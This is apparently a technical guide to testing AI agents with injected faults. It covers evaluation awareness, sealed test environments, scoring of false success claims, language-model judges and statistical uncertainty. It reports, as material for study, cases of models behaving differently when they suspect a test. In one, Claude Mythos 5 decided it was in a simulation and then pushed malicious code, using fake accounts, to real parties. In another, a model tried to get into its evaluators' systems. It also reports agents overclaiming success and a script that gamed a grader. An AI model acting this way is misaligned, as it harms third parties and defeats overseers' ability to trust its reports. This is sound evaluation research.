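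OpenAI found that models behaved worse, not better, when they knew they were being watched. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes the study, in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They mentioned being evaluated in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test cases, against 4.6 to 23.5 percent in real use.

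The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they suspected a test. They succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but 22.8 percent of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material, presumably because they mistook the genuine warning for an attack. An agent in a failure test could likewise mistake an error message for an attack and ignore it. The test cases only approximately matched real ones, but models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for comparing them.

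More worryingly, an agent may decide its surroundings aren't real when they are. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined security exercises in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems. The prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation. It uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it.

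Anthropic then restarted the model from points in the middle of the run and edited the evidence it saw. When the evidence made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic also showed each tool result by itself to fresh copies of the model, which were much more likely to take it as a sign of a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue the task.

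If an agent overwrites a customer's records and its trace contains the words "this is only a simulation", the tester can't safely dismiss the result, because the agent might reason the same way in real use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated a separate incident in AISI's own testing. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, they also recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has reasoned that its environment is simulated.

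Good behaviour is also hard to interpret. Newer Claude models took harmful actions less often in simulated versions of these incidents. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

A tester can start by searching every trace for signs that the agent suspects a test, recording when the suspicion first appears and what the agent thinks is being tested. If suspicion is just as common in runs without faults, something in the set-up is causing it. If it usually follows the fault, the fault needs to look more natural. The tester shouldn't simply discard the runs where the agent was suspicious, because the faults that an agent notices most easily may also be the ones that arouse suspicion.

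Comparing runs in which the agent suspected a test with the other runs gives only weak evidence of cause, since a difficult task may produce both suspicion and failure. Anthropic's stronger method is to restart the agent just before the fault, change the clue that gave the test away, and see whether the agent acts differently. Searching traces also misses whatever the agent doesn't write down. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, so a trace with no mention of a test is limited evidence that the agent suspected nothing.

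### Why hidden faults need a sealed environment

A persistent fault blocks the ordinary route to the agent's goal, and some agents will look for another route outside the test. UK AISI describes a security test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. Failure tests include such impossible tasks on purpose.

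Hiding the faults adds to the risk, because the agent doesn't know that the obstacle is artificial or that stopping is the right answer. Järviniemi and colleagues investigated an incident in a test where AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. These were hacking exercises with some safeguards switched off, so an agent that books hotels is much less likely to do anything similar, but it could still email a real hotel or charge a real card.

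The network itself has to block outside access. In Anthropic's four incidents, the prompts stated that there was no internet access, but the connection was open. Before each set of runs, the tester should try to reach an outside address from inside the environment and confirm that the attempt fails. Accounts, payment cards and passwords should be fakes that work only on copies of the real services.

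A person or an automated monitor should also watch the runs as they happen. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reconsidered the design of its tests before resuming the riskiest ones. The monitor shouldn't rely on the agent's own account of its situation. Anthropic found that one kind of monitor, which reads the model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's conclusion that the environment was simulated.

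SRE-Marathon routes every action that could change the system through a layer that confines the action to the test's own resources and records forbidden attempts. Those records are worth keeping as results because they show what the agent would have done without the layer.

Sealing the test environment makes the test harder to conceal, because an agent that finds no internet access, or notices that a copied service behaves oddly, has another reason to suspect a test. The tester can reduce this problem by choosing tasks that would normally run on a closed company network. If sealing and concealment still conflict, sealing should come first, because harm to people who never agreed to take part is worse than losing some data to an agent's suspicion.

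### When to announce the faults

There is a good case for telling the agent to expect faults. A company can easily add a warning to its agent's instructions, and ToolMaze suggests that many agents would benefit. An agent that normally runs with such a warning would look worse than it is if tested without one. Announcing the faults can also make comparisons between agents fairer, because in an unannounced test, an agent that guesses that faults are being injected in effect has a warning that the others lack.

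The main objection to warning the agent is that faults can be much more common in a test than in deployment. If half the test runs contain a fault, a warned agent does well by doubting everything. In a service where one call in a thousand fails, the same habit wastes time and may lead the agent to reject good results. A warning can also be too specific. "Tools sometimes return wrong data" is fair if the agent will get the same warning in deployment, but "confirmations from the airline may be false" reveals which fault is being tested.

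Running both versions, with and without a warning, separates two weaknesses that need different fixes. An agent that succeeds only when warned, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did with loud transient faults, has the necessary skill but doesn't use it by default, so better instructions may be enough. An agent that fails either way, as MiniMax-M2.7 usually did with silent faults, needs a better model or an outside check on its tools.

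A tester who can run only one version should use the exact instructions the agent will have in deployment, without mentioning the test. Running versions both with and without a warning is worthwhile when the agent does badly and its developers need to know why, when they are deciding whether to add a warning, or when the results will rank models that other people will deploy with their own instructions. The tester should then also run the clean tasks with the warning, which ToolMaze apparently didn't do, because a warning that helps the agent handle faults may make it worse at ordinary work.

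## Scoring what the agent did

The tester has to check the final state of the environment before relying on the agent's account of it, as the false confirmation in the booking run showed. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this state the *outcome*. The agent's closing message still matters, because the user will act on it, but the tester should score it separately.

### When the report and the final state disagree

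*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often agents wrongly claim success in runs with no injected faults. Agents from eight model families failed 1,730 of 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. In 36 percent of the failures, the final message described an action, such as a refund, that had never happened. In another 44 percent, the agent either admitted it couldn't finish or handed the customer to a person. The remaining messages were ambiguous.

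Agents falsely claimed success in 45 percent of failures on airline tasks and 47 percent on retail tasks, but only 3 percent on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. That check may explain the low rate, but one such setting isn't enough to show that it does.

Agents that control robots also claim to have completed tasks they failed. In *RUIBench* (2026), Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1 percent of its failed runs and Codex in 70.9 percent. Many of these failures were visible in camera images the agent already had. A fresh judge that saw only the final images recognised 70.2 percent of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9 percent of Codex's. Telling the agent whenever an individual action failed helped little, lowering the share of failed runs that ended in a claim of completion from 87.5 to 81.2 percent.

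*CodeActionBench* (2026) makes the comparison easy to score by requiring the agent to state at the end whether it succeeded. An *overclaim* reports success after a failure, and an *underclaim* reports failure after a success. Underclaims can also do harm. If the booking agent wrongly reports that it couldn't move the flight, the traveller may buy a second ticket. The benchmark counts runs with no claim separately, because an agent that runs out of time can't report whether it succeeded.

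Checking the final state can also give the wrong score. The tester may define the correct state too narrowly. Anthropic describes a flight-booking problem in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better, but failed because its solution didn't match the grader's answer. An agent can also reach the correct state by the wrong means. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues, who found procedural violations, such as skipped policy checks, in 27 to 78 percent of the runs scored as successes on an earlier customer-service benchmark.

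### What each measure leaves out

No single number covers everything a tester wants to know about a run with faults.

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | Runs that end in the correct state | How the agent got there and what else it changed |
| Recovery rate | Recoveries among runs that met the fault | Runs in which the agent never met the fault |
| Recovery cost | Tool calls beyond the shortest recovery | Whether the extra calls were sensible checks |
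| Time to detect or repair | Time from injection to a report or a working repair | Faults the agent never detected or repaired |
| Collateral damage | Harm outside the task | Harm that the agent failed to prevent |
| Duplicated actions | Actions that took effect more than once | Actions that never took effect |
| Honest stop | Impossible tasks that the agent abandons and reports | Possible tasks that it abandons needlessly |

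**Recovery rate** has two common meanings. Under the stricter one, an agent recovers only if it reaches the correct final state. The looser one, which Zhu and colleagues use in ToolMaze, doesn't require the agent to finish the task. When warned about tool failures, Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered in 53 percent of the runs where it met a loud persistent fault, but it completed or rightly abandoned only 42.5 percent of all tasks with such a fault. The 53 percent would therefore be too high as an estimate of how often the agent handles a task correctly when a tool is broken.

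**Recovery cost** in ToolMaze compares the number of tool calls the agent made after the fault, *c*, with the smallest number that would have been enough, *c\**. For a successful run, the cost is

1 − *c\** ÷ *c*

If four calls were enough and the agent made ten, the penalty is 0.6. A failed run gets a penalty of 1. Zhu and colleagues average the penalty over all runs and count a run in which the agent never met the fault as zero, which can favour an agent that recovers less often. Suppose agent X meets the fault in 40 of 100 runs and fails every time, while agent Y meets it in all 100 and always recovers with twice the necessary calls. X's average penalty is 0.40 and Y's is 0.50. Averaged only over runs in which the agent met the fault, X's is 1.00 and Y's is 0.50. The measure also penalises caution, because an agent that opens the itinerary before resending a flight change makes more calls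 than one that resends blindly and happens to be right.

**Time to repair** is misleading if it covers only successful repairs. Suppose one agent repairs ten faults in 600 seconds each, while another repairs one in 120 seconds and leaves the other nine unrepaired. The second agent's median repair time would be one fifth of the first's. SREGym, by Clark and colleagues, avoids this by counting each timed-out run as 1,800 seconds, the full time limit. The first agent then averages 600 seconds and the second 1,632. Because this average depends on the limit, the tester has to use the same limit for every agent.

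In SRE-Marathon, the benchmark with overlapping faults in a live service, Tian and colleagues compute each median time only over the faults that reached the stage being timed. One method, RAG, had a median of 200 seconds to detect a fault and 68 seconds to locate a cause. The second median is lower because the two cover different sets of faults, not because RAG located causes before detecting problems.

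**Collateral damage** can mean reckless actions or actual harm, and Tian and colleagues measure both. Their intervention risk is the share of actions that fell outside the area affected by the incident or broke a safety rule. If an agent carries out ten actions, two of them outside that area, and also attempts one forbidden operation, its risk is 3 ÷ 11, or 27 percent. Their service degradation measure estimates how many user requests failed or took longer than 2.5 seconds. It expresses this as a percentage of the same count from a run with the same faults and no agent, so a value above 100 means users were worse off with the agent than without it.

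An agent can have low intervention risk but high service degradation. RAG with Kimi K2.5 had an intervention risk of 1.5 percent and a service degradation of 150.5 percent. A badly chosen restart of the right service is within scope but still interrupts users. Some of the excess degradation may also be chance, because the comparison uses a single recording without an agent. ORBIT, a method that never acted on the system, scored 92.8 percent with the same model, so differences of 7 points can arise without any intervention. Another method scored 124.3 percent after only five actions in three runs. Testers using this measure should record several runs without an agent to see how much it varies.

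An agent that honestly stops when no solution exists deserves full credit, but a test with too many impossible tasks rewards giving up. Because a quarter of ToolMaze's tasks have no substitute tools, an agent that abandoned every task could score about 25 percent under silent persistent faults, assuming the grader didn't require it to reach the fault first. That would beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which both scored below 10 percent without a warning. The same agent would score zero on tasks without injected faults, which would show that it always quits. Testers should therefore report correct stops and needless stops side by side.

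### The Marathon-Score and partial credit

Tian and colleagues combine several of these measures into one number, the Marathon-Score. For each fault, the agent can earn three equal parts of the credit, in this order:

1. It links the fault's alerts to an incident report. Each report can match only one fault, so an agent that puts every alert in one report gets credit for one fault at most.
2. It correctly names the service at fault and the exact item responsible, such as a particular setting.
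3. It repairs the fault before the program removes it, and the symptoms don't return in the meantime. A restart that helps for two minutes earns nothing.

Let *a*, *b* and *c* be 1 if the agent passed the first, second and third stage for a fault, and 0 if it didn't. Let *d* be 1 if the agent attempted a forbidden operation at any point in the run, and 0 otherwise. With *N* faults, the score is

100 × (1 − *d*/2) × (1/*N*) × Σ (*a* + *ab* + *abc*)/3

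The products enforce the order, so a correct diagnosis counts only if the agent also linked the alerts. Suppose there are three faults, and the agent completes one stage for the first, two for the second and all three for the third. The faults earn 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which average to a score of 66.7. If the agent also attempted a forbidden operation, the score falls to 33.3. An agent that links every alert, diagnoses and repairs nothing, and attempts no forbidden operation also scores 33.3, so the score alone doesn't show whether an agent repaired a fault or attempted something dangerous.

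Something close to the second case occurred in the experiment. ORBIT scored 25.6 with Kimi K2.5 without correctly locating or repairing any faults. Hard-coded rules in its harness group the alerts and publish the groups before the model sees them. These rules linked the alerts of 76.8 percent of faults with either of the models tested, so nearly all of ORBIT's score came from the harness. RAG located the causes of 39.8 percent of faults, which seems more useful, but scored only 23.5 because it linked fewer alerts.

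The fixed order also gave OpenSRE, an agent built for this kind of work, a surprisingly low score of 3.7 with Kimi K2.5. It located the causes of 20.0 percent of faults but correctly linked the alerts of only 9.3 percent. An engineer who received the right diagnosis might not care much that the agent had linked the alerts badly.

There is still a good argument for partial credit. Only Keep-agent took any fault through all three stages, so a score that counted only complete successes would have given the other nine methods zero. Partial credit shows which of them made progress. But readers may mistake the total for a measure of how well an agent keeps a service running. Keep-agent had the best score, 41.3, but it repaired only 1.7 percent of faults.

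The problem gets worse if developers train agents on the score, a use that Tian and colleagues suggest for their measures. Linking alerts is the easiest stage, so training may improve that first without improving repairs. Publishing the three rates beside the total would make this visible. A tester who cares mainly about repairs could also give the last stage more than a third of the credit.

The penalty for attempting a forbidden operation is similarly blunt. It applies even if the safety layer blocks the attempt, which is sensible because the agent still tried. But fifty attempts lower the score no more than one does, and an agent that would have scored 90 gets 45, which is more than the best method scored in the experiment. The three forbidden operations were reading protected secrets, deleting the test's whole working area and editing the benchmark's rules. No method attempted any of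 them, so the penalty never affected the ranking. Actions on the wrong service don't lower the score. If even one instance of an action would be unacceptable in deployment, it's safer to fail the whole run when the agent attempts it.

### Actions that happen twice

Many tests can't detect a duplicated action. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) points out that several studies score recovery by task success, so a duplicate costs the agent nothing. Even a check of the final state may miss one. By comparing his separate record of what reached the target with the software's own log, Xu could tell four problems apart:

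- A *duplicate effect* is an action that took effect more than once.
- A *lost effect* is an action that the software reported as complete but that never happened.
- An *orphaned effect* is an action that happened but that the software never recorded as finished.
- An *ambiguous outcome* is one where the software can't tell whether the action happened.

When a reply was lost or delayed, the simpler versions of Xu's software repeated all 32 alerts and all 34 ticket updates, 66 actions in total. A repeated alert shows up as an extra entry, but a repeated identical update may leave the ticket looking correct, and a tester who compared only the final ticket with the expected one would miss it. The software never duplicated the 34 changes to a case's status, because the target system rejected a change if the case's status had already changed. The choice of task can therefore hide an agent's tendency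 to repeat actions.

Preventing duplicates doesn't guarantee that the task gets done. *UndoBench* (2026) tested two models on a server that recognised and ignored repeated requests. None of the 960 runs produced a duplicate, but some still failed. In four of the failed runs, the server handled the repeated request correctly, but the model then produced an empty or unreadable tool call and never completed the required audit log.

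### Safe success in MedToolFault

A stricter alternative to partial credit is to pass a run only if it meets every requirement. *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (Zhan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that work with simulated patient records. A run counts as a *safe success* only if the agent gives the correct answer, makes every required change and makes no forbidden one. Forbidden changes include writing to the wrong patient's record, creating a duplicate and adding something unnecessary. The paper also reports these *unsafe states* separately. Leaving out a required entry fails the run but doesn't make it unsafe.

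The test has 255 tasks, of which 60 require the agent to write to the record. Its faults fall into six classes:

- a request parameter that no longer works under its old name
- a temporary server error
- stale or incomplete data
- data from another patient
- a preliminary result that conflicts with the final one
- a write whose reply times out

Eight small open models made up nine agents, because one model ran both with and without extended reasoning. Each agent attempted the clean tasks and 806 versions with a fault.

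On tasks they had solved without faults, configurations failed in 32.2 to 67.8 percent of runs with a fault. Over all tasks, the safe success rate of Qwen3-8B with extended reasoning, the best performer without faults, fell from 87.8 to 44.8 percent when faults were injected. The failure rates can't be used to rank the models, because each model was tested only on the tasks it had solved, which numbered 224 for Qwen3-8B and 34 for Llama-3.1-8B. Larger models might cope better with faults.

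Zhan and colleagues tested several ways of handling the timeouts, which all returned the same error message. In 60 trials the write had succeeded before the timeout, and in another 60 it hadn't happened. When the write had succeeded, Qwen3-8B with extended reasoning made 51 duplicate records with plain automatic retries and 5 when the model chose how to respond. Neither approach produced duplicates in the other 60 trials.

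The researchers also built MedGuard, software that sits between the agent and its tools. When the outcome of a write is unclear, MedGuard compares the relevant entries in the patient's record with a copy from before the write, and repeats the request only if nothing new has appeared. With MedGuard, no configuration made a duplicate after these timeouts. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-mini made none without it either, but they seldom completed the tasks, so this is weak evidence that they handle timeouts safely.

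MedGuard raised safe success by 13.7 to 46.6 percentage points in every configuration, measured on the tasks that configuration had solved cleanly. Unsafe states also increased for some models. The table shows safe success over all 806 runs with a fault, and unsafe states among the 202 of those runs that required a write.

| Model | Safe success, without → with MedGuard | Unsafe states, without → with MedGuard |
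|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 37.5% → 46.0% | 67 → 5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.2% → 75.9% | 36 → 13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.6% → 13.5% | 125 → 174 |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.7% → 14.1% | 22 → 71 |

Safe success and unsafe states can both rise because a run can also fail through omission. If an agent that used to give up starts writing to the record, some of its new entries will be right and others wrong. The gains may also come from different tasks than the harm. In a follow-up with altered clinical decisions, Ministral-3-8B's safe success rose by about 23 points, while its unsafe states rose from 172 to 307 among the 504 runs that required a write. Zhan and colleagues found that the gain didn't come from better performance on those runs.

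The reverse happened to Qwen3.5-9B in another follow-up. MedGuard reduced its unsafe states from 12 to zero, but its safe successes fell from 481 to 297 out of 732. In the runs that no longer succeeded, MedGuard had replaced detailed error messages with a general one, and the agent kept sending the same invalid request and never made the required entry. Judged by unsafe states alone, this would have looked like an improvement. For tasks that require a change, the clearest report shows how often the agent made the change correctly, how often it left it out, and how often it did something forbidden.

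When the test briefly hid a successful write from MedGuard's check, all four models in the follow-up failed all 60 runs. MedGuard found no new entry, so it presumably wrote a second one. A tester's check can also miss a write if it reads the record too early, so it should wait until all pending operations have finished.

### State checks and language-model judges

A program can confirm that a reservation exists, but it can't easily decide whether a written diagnosis is right. Tian and colleagues require an exact match with a list of accepted names, which makes scoring repeatable but gives no credit to an agent that describes the right cause in different words. Clark and colleagues found that such matching often marked correct diagnoses as wrong. SREGym therefore uses a program to check the repair and a language model to judge the diagnosis.

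The judge receives the true cause and the agent's diagnosis, then answers nine yes-or-no questions. Three are about whether the agent found where the fault began, three about whether it described the fault correctly, and three about whether it got the extent of the damage right. One question, for example, is whether the diagnosis includes concrete details, such as the wrong port number. A diagnosis needs at least seven yeses to pass, so it fails if all three answers in any group are no.

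To validate the judge, Clark and colleagues had an expert label 100 diagnoses. The default judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with the expert on 95 of them, for a reported *Cohen's kappa* of 0.90. Kappa corrects for chance agreement and equals (*p* − *e*) ÷ (1 − *e*), where *p* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected by chance. With *e* at about 0.50, this gives (0.95 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.90.

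Two other judges agreed with the expert less often, with kappas of 0.70 for GPT-5.4 and 0.76 for Kimi K2.5, but their kappa with each other was 0.94. Clark and colleagues take this as a sign that the checklist matters more than the choice of model. It could equally mean that the two models make the same mistakes, so agreement between judges doesn't replace comparing each one with a person. A tester who chose GPT-5.4 would also have disagreed with the expert three times as often. Sonnet 4.6 also ran two of the four agents it judged, so testers could calculate its agreement with the expert separately for each agent, in case it favours its own diagnoses.

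Judges do much worse when they have to work out whether a task was completed. Advani tested five models as judges of customer-service conversations, using five prompts. He scored them by the probability that a judge would find a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, where guessing gives 0.50. No combination of model and prompt exceeded 0.65, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to believe confident closing messages, whatever had happened. A simple classifier based on word patterns reached 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may do better.

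The main difference between the two experiments is probably the information the judge had. In SREGym, the judge compared a diagnosis with the known answer, while Advani's judges had to infer from a conversation whether a database had changed. Someone running an injected-failure test can have a program check the database, then give the judge the verified result and a narrower question, such as whether the agent's final message makes clear that the flight hasn't moved.

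A program can also check the wrong thing. Clark and colleagues report that in ITBench, an earlier benchmark for the same kind of work, a script that kept restarting programs could "solve" 8 of 18 repair problems. The restarts cleared the alert without fixing the fault, and the grader checked only the alert. SREGym instead checks whether users' requests succeed and whether the system is healthy. A tester can run a few deliberately useless agents through the grader, such as one that restarts everything, one that always gives up and one that always claims success. If any of them scores well, the grader needs fixing before it is used to score other agents.

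## Controls, repeated runs and uncertainty

An agent may fail a run with an injected fault for reasons unrelated to the fault. It may lack the skill for the task, or it may solve the task only some of the time. The tester therefore needs to run every task without injected faults, and to do so more than once, because the same agent can get different results from the same starting point.

### How much clean runs differ

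In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, as noted earlier, two clean runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3 percent of the time. Runs with a fault matched a clean run at these rates:

- 60.4 percent with a corrupted value
- 59.6 percent with a timeout
- 59.2 percent with a renamed parameter
- 39.9 percent with a missing tool

Only the missing tool clearly lowered recovery. For each of the other three faults, the drop was 3 or 4 points, which could easily be chance. A tester who expected an unaffected agent to match its clean run every time would have blamed each of those three faults for spoiling about 40 percent of runs.

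Each agent needs its own baseline. Two clean runs agreed 84.4 percent of the time for the standard version of Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 41.7 percent for three of the other models. An agreement rate of 60 percent under a fault would therefore be a serious loss for Haiku 4.5 but no loss for those three.

The comparison for the missing tool is slightly uneven. The experimenters dropped the 29 percent of missing-tool trials in which the agent never called the tool, but they kept all the clean runs in the baseline. A stricter baseline would use only clean runs in which the agent called the same tool.

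In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured run-to-run variation on 500 programming tasks. They tested three models in two harnesses at two settings of *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Each of the 12 combinations attempted every task ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs. Each combination's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then followed different strategies.

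Scores varied about as much at a temperature of zero, which in theory should make a model repeat itself exactly. That setting also changed what the researchers were measuring, since one model's average score in one harness fell from 31.4 to 20.4 percent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. Doing so changes the agent, and it can also turn a task that the agent solves half the time into one it always or never solves. This moves the variation from between runs to between tasks, where repeating the runs can't reduce it.

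### Which runs to count

A tester can calculate success under a fault over all tasks, over the tasks that the agent solves without the fault, or over the runs in which the fault fired. *UndoBench* reports the first two for agents that didn't receive confirmation of a change that had taken effect. It paired each of 2,880 faulted runs with a fault-free run on the same random seed. Agents succeeded in 83.54 percent of the fault-free runs. With the fault, they succeeded in 39.03 percent of all runs, or 46.72 percent of those whose fault-free partner had succeeded. There was one task that no agent solved without the fault, so the second rate is undefined for that task.

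The choice can change which agent looks better. In this invented example, two agents each attempt 100 tasks twice, once in a clean run and once with a planned fault. If an agent fails a task in the clean run, it also fails that task in the run with the planned fault.

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved in the clean run | 90 | 60 |
| Runs in which the fault fired | 90 | 50 |
| Successes in all runs with a planned fault | 54 | 45 |
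| Successes in runs where the fault fired | 45 | 20 |
| Success rate over all tasks | **54%** | 45% |
| Success rate over cleanly solved tasks | 60% | **75%** |
| Success rate over runs where the fault fired | **50%** | 40% |

Y leads on the second rate because that rate excludes the 40 tasks Y can't do and includes 25 successes in which the fault never fired. X had only 9 such successes. If the tester counts only runs in which the fault fired on a task the agent had solved cleanly, X succeeds in 45 of 81 (56 percent) and Y in 20 of 35 (57 percent). The two agents handle the fault about equally well, and X leads over all tasks because it is better at the tasks themselves.

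Even that comparison uses different tasks for each agent, and X's 81 tasks probably include harder ones. A fairer test of fault handling uses only the tasks that both agents solve without injected failures, though this makes the sample smaller.

Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, use a fourth denominator, the number of failures the system detected. A system that misses most faults can still score well on this rate, so they also report how often a system returns a wrong answer without detecting an error.

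One clean run, with no injected faults, is a poor test of whether an agent can do a task. Suppose an agent has a 70 percent chance of solving each of 100 tasks. It solves about 70 in the first clean run, but would solve only about 49 of those 70 in a second. A fault with no effect would therefore appear to break 30 percent of the tasks the agent had solved. The tester can correct for this by giving every task a second clean run and comparing the failures in that run with the failures under the fault.

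The main result should be the success rate over all tasks, because a failure affects the user whatever caused it. The tester should also report the success rate without injected faults, how often the fault fired, and the success rate in runs where it fired. Readers can then see whether an agent did badly because of the fault or because of the task.

### Success on every attempt

An agent with an 80 percent success rate may fail the same fifth of its tasks every time, or fail each task one time in five. A measure called *pass^k* separates these cases. It is the probability that an agent succeeds on all of *k* attempts at the same task. If the agent succeeded in *c* of *n* runs, the estimate is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from the successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* from all the runs:

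pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

With 4 successes in 5 runs, 6 of the 10 possible pairs consist of two successes, so pass^2 is 0.6. Squaring the success rate gives 0.64. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows that this shortcut overestimates pass^2 on average. The tester calculates pass^k for each task, then averages over the tasks.

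One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4 percent of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9 percent at least once in five attempts, and 15.5 percent in all five. If it had had a 34.4 percent chance on every task, it would have solved only about 0.5 percent in all five. The actual figure is much higher because the agent solved some tasks almost every time and others almost never. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves more generally that when attempts share something that affects their success, such as the task's difficulty, pass^k is at least as high as the average success rate raised to the power *k*.

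The estimate also assumes that earlier attempts don't affect later ones, as Wang and colleagues point out, so each attempt needs a fresh environment. In a failure test, the tester must also decide whether the *k* attempts use the same fault schedule. If they do, pass^k measures how consistently the agent handles those particular faults, whereas using a new schedule for each attempt makes the result also depend on which faults the agent happened to get.

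Aayush Gupta's ReliabilityBench extends pass^k to a surface, *R*(*k*, ε, λ), which gives the average pass^k when the tester rewords the tasks with intensity ε and injects faults with intensity λ. At ε = 0.1, the rewording makes changes such as substituting synonyms and reformatting dates. At ε = 0.2, it also adds irrelevant details and corrections partway through the request. At λ = 0.2, the injector is set to disrupt about 17.5 percent of tool calls.

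With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the success rate fell from 96.88 percent with the original wording to 88.12 percent with rewording at ε = 0.2. Raising the fault parameter λ from 0 to 0.2 lowered the simple agent's success rate by 7.5 points and the reflective agent's by 10. With rewording and faults together, success fell to 84.0 percent.

This surface is based on less data than the formula suggests, since the experiment used 20 tasks, two fault levels and only *k* = 2. The paper reports 96.88 percent as both the single-attempt rate and pass^2. It is almost certainly the single-attempt rate, because it matches 155 successes in 160 runs and no whole number of the 80 pairs produces it. Those 160 runs appear to include the ones with faults, so the figure isn't a clean baseline.

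The paper also concludes that rate limits, which make a service refuse calls that come too often, do the most harm. Agents passed 75 of 80 runs (93.75 percent) with rate limits alone and 77 of 80 (96.25 percent) with a mixture of faults, a difference of two runs.

### How many runs are enough

Repeated runs of a task are not independent pieces of evidence, because a hard task tends to produce failures every time. The *within-task correlation*, ρ, measures how far this is true. It is the share of all the variation in results that lies between tasks, with the rest lying between runs of the same task. If every task has *m* runs, the number of independent runs that would carry the same information is

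total runs ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Suppose a tester runs 40 tasks five times each and the agent succeeds half the time. If all 200 runs were independent, the 95 percent margin of error would be about 7 points either way. If the correlation between runs of the same task (ρ) is 0.5, the number of runs is divided by 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The 200 runs are then equivalent to about 67 independent runs, and the margin is about 12 points. A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports values from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, whose questions require tools and several steps, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on a set that requires searching several documents.

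The tester can get a smaller margin from the same 200 runs by using more tasks. The table assumes the same correlation and success rate.

| Design | Worth in independent runs | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks, 1 run each | 200 | 7 points |
| 100 tasks, 2 runs each | 133 | 8 points |
| 40 tasks, 5 runs each | 67 | 12 points |
| 20 tasks, 10 runs each | 36 | 16 points |

Even an unlimited number of runs on the 40 tasks would leave a margin of 11 points. Mustahsan and colleagues therefore recommend adding tasks before adding repeats. A tester still needs some repeats to estimate pass^k and to see how much clean runs vary.

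These margins apply to claims about tasks in general. Milletarì and Kundu distinguish such claims from claims about the chosen tasks alone, for which task difficulty adds no uncertainty. In the example, the margin for the 40 chosen tasks alone is only about 5 points. Milletarì and Kundu also simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. Treating all 400 runs as independent made the standard error, which sets the width of the margin, 2.93 times too small.

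Variants of one scenario cause the same problem as repeated runs. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests recommendations for industrial maintenance with about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Answers to questions about the same rule were so similar that the whole benchmark provided only about as much information as 130 independent questions. Accounting for this widened the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 points. A failure test that injects ten versions of one fault into one task has much the same problem.

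### What pairing recovers

To compare two agents, or one agent with and without a fault, the tester should use the same tasks for both and subtract the scores task by task. Much of the variation in difficulty then cancels out. If *A* and *B* are the standard errors of the two average scores and *r* is the correlation between their scores on each task, Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

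√(*A*² + *B*² − 2*rAB*)

In the example with 40 tasks, each agent's margin is 12 points. If the two agents attempted different tasks, the margin on the difference between them would be 17 points. If they attempt the same tasks and *r* is 0.5, the margin on the difference falls to 12 points. It is smallest when exactly the same tasks are hard for both agents. Then *r* is about 0.83 and the margin is 7 points, all of it from run-to-run variation, which pairing by task can't remove.

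Using the same random seed for both agents removes another source of luck, the random choice of faults. Scores in SRE-Marathon varied so much with the seed that two equally good agents could easily score far apart on different seeds. A shared seed controls only the random choices the tester's software makes with it, so the model may still act differently on each run. If the injector draws a random number at each tool call, one extra call by an agent shifts all its later faults, which is another reason to tie each fault to an event.

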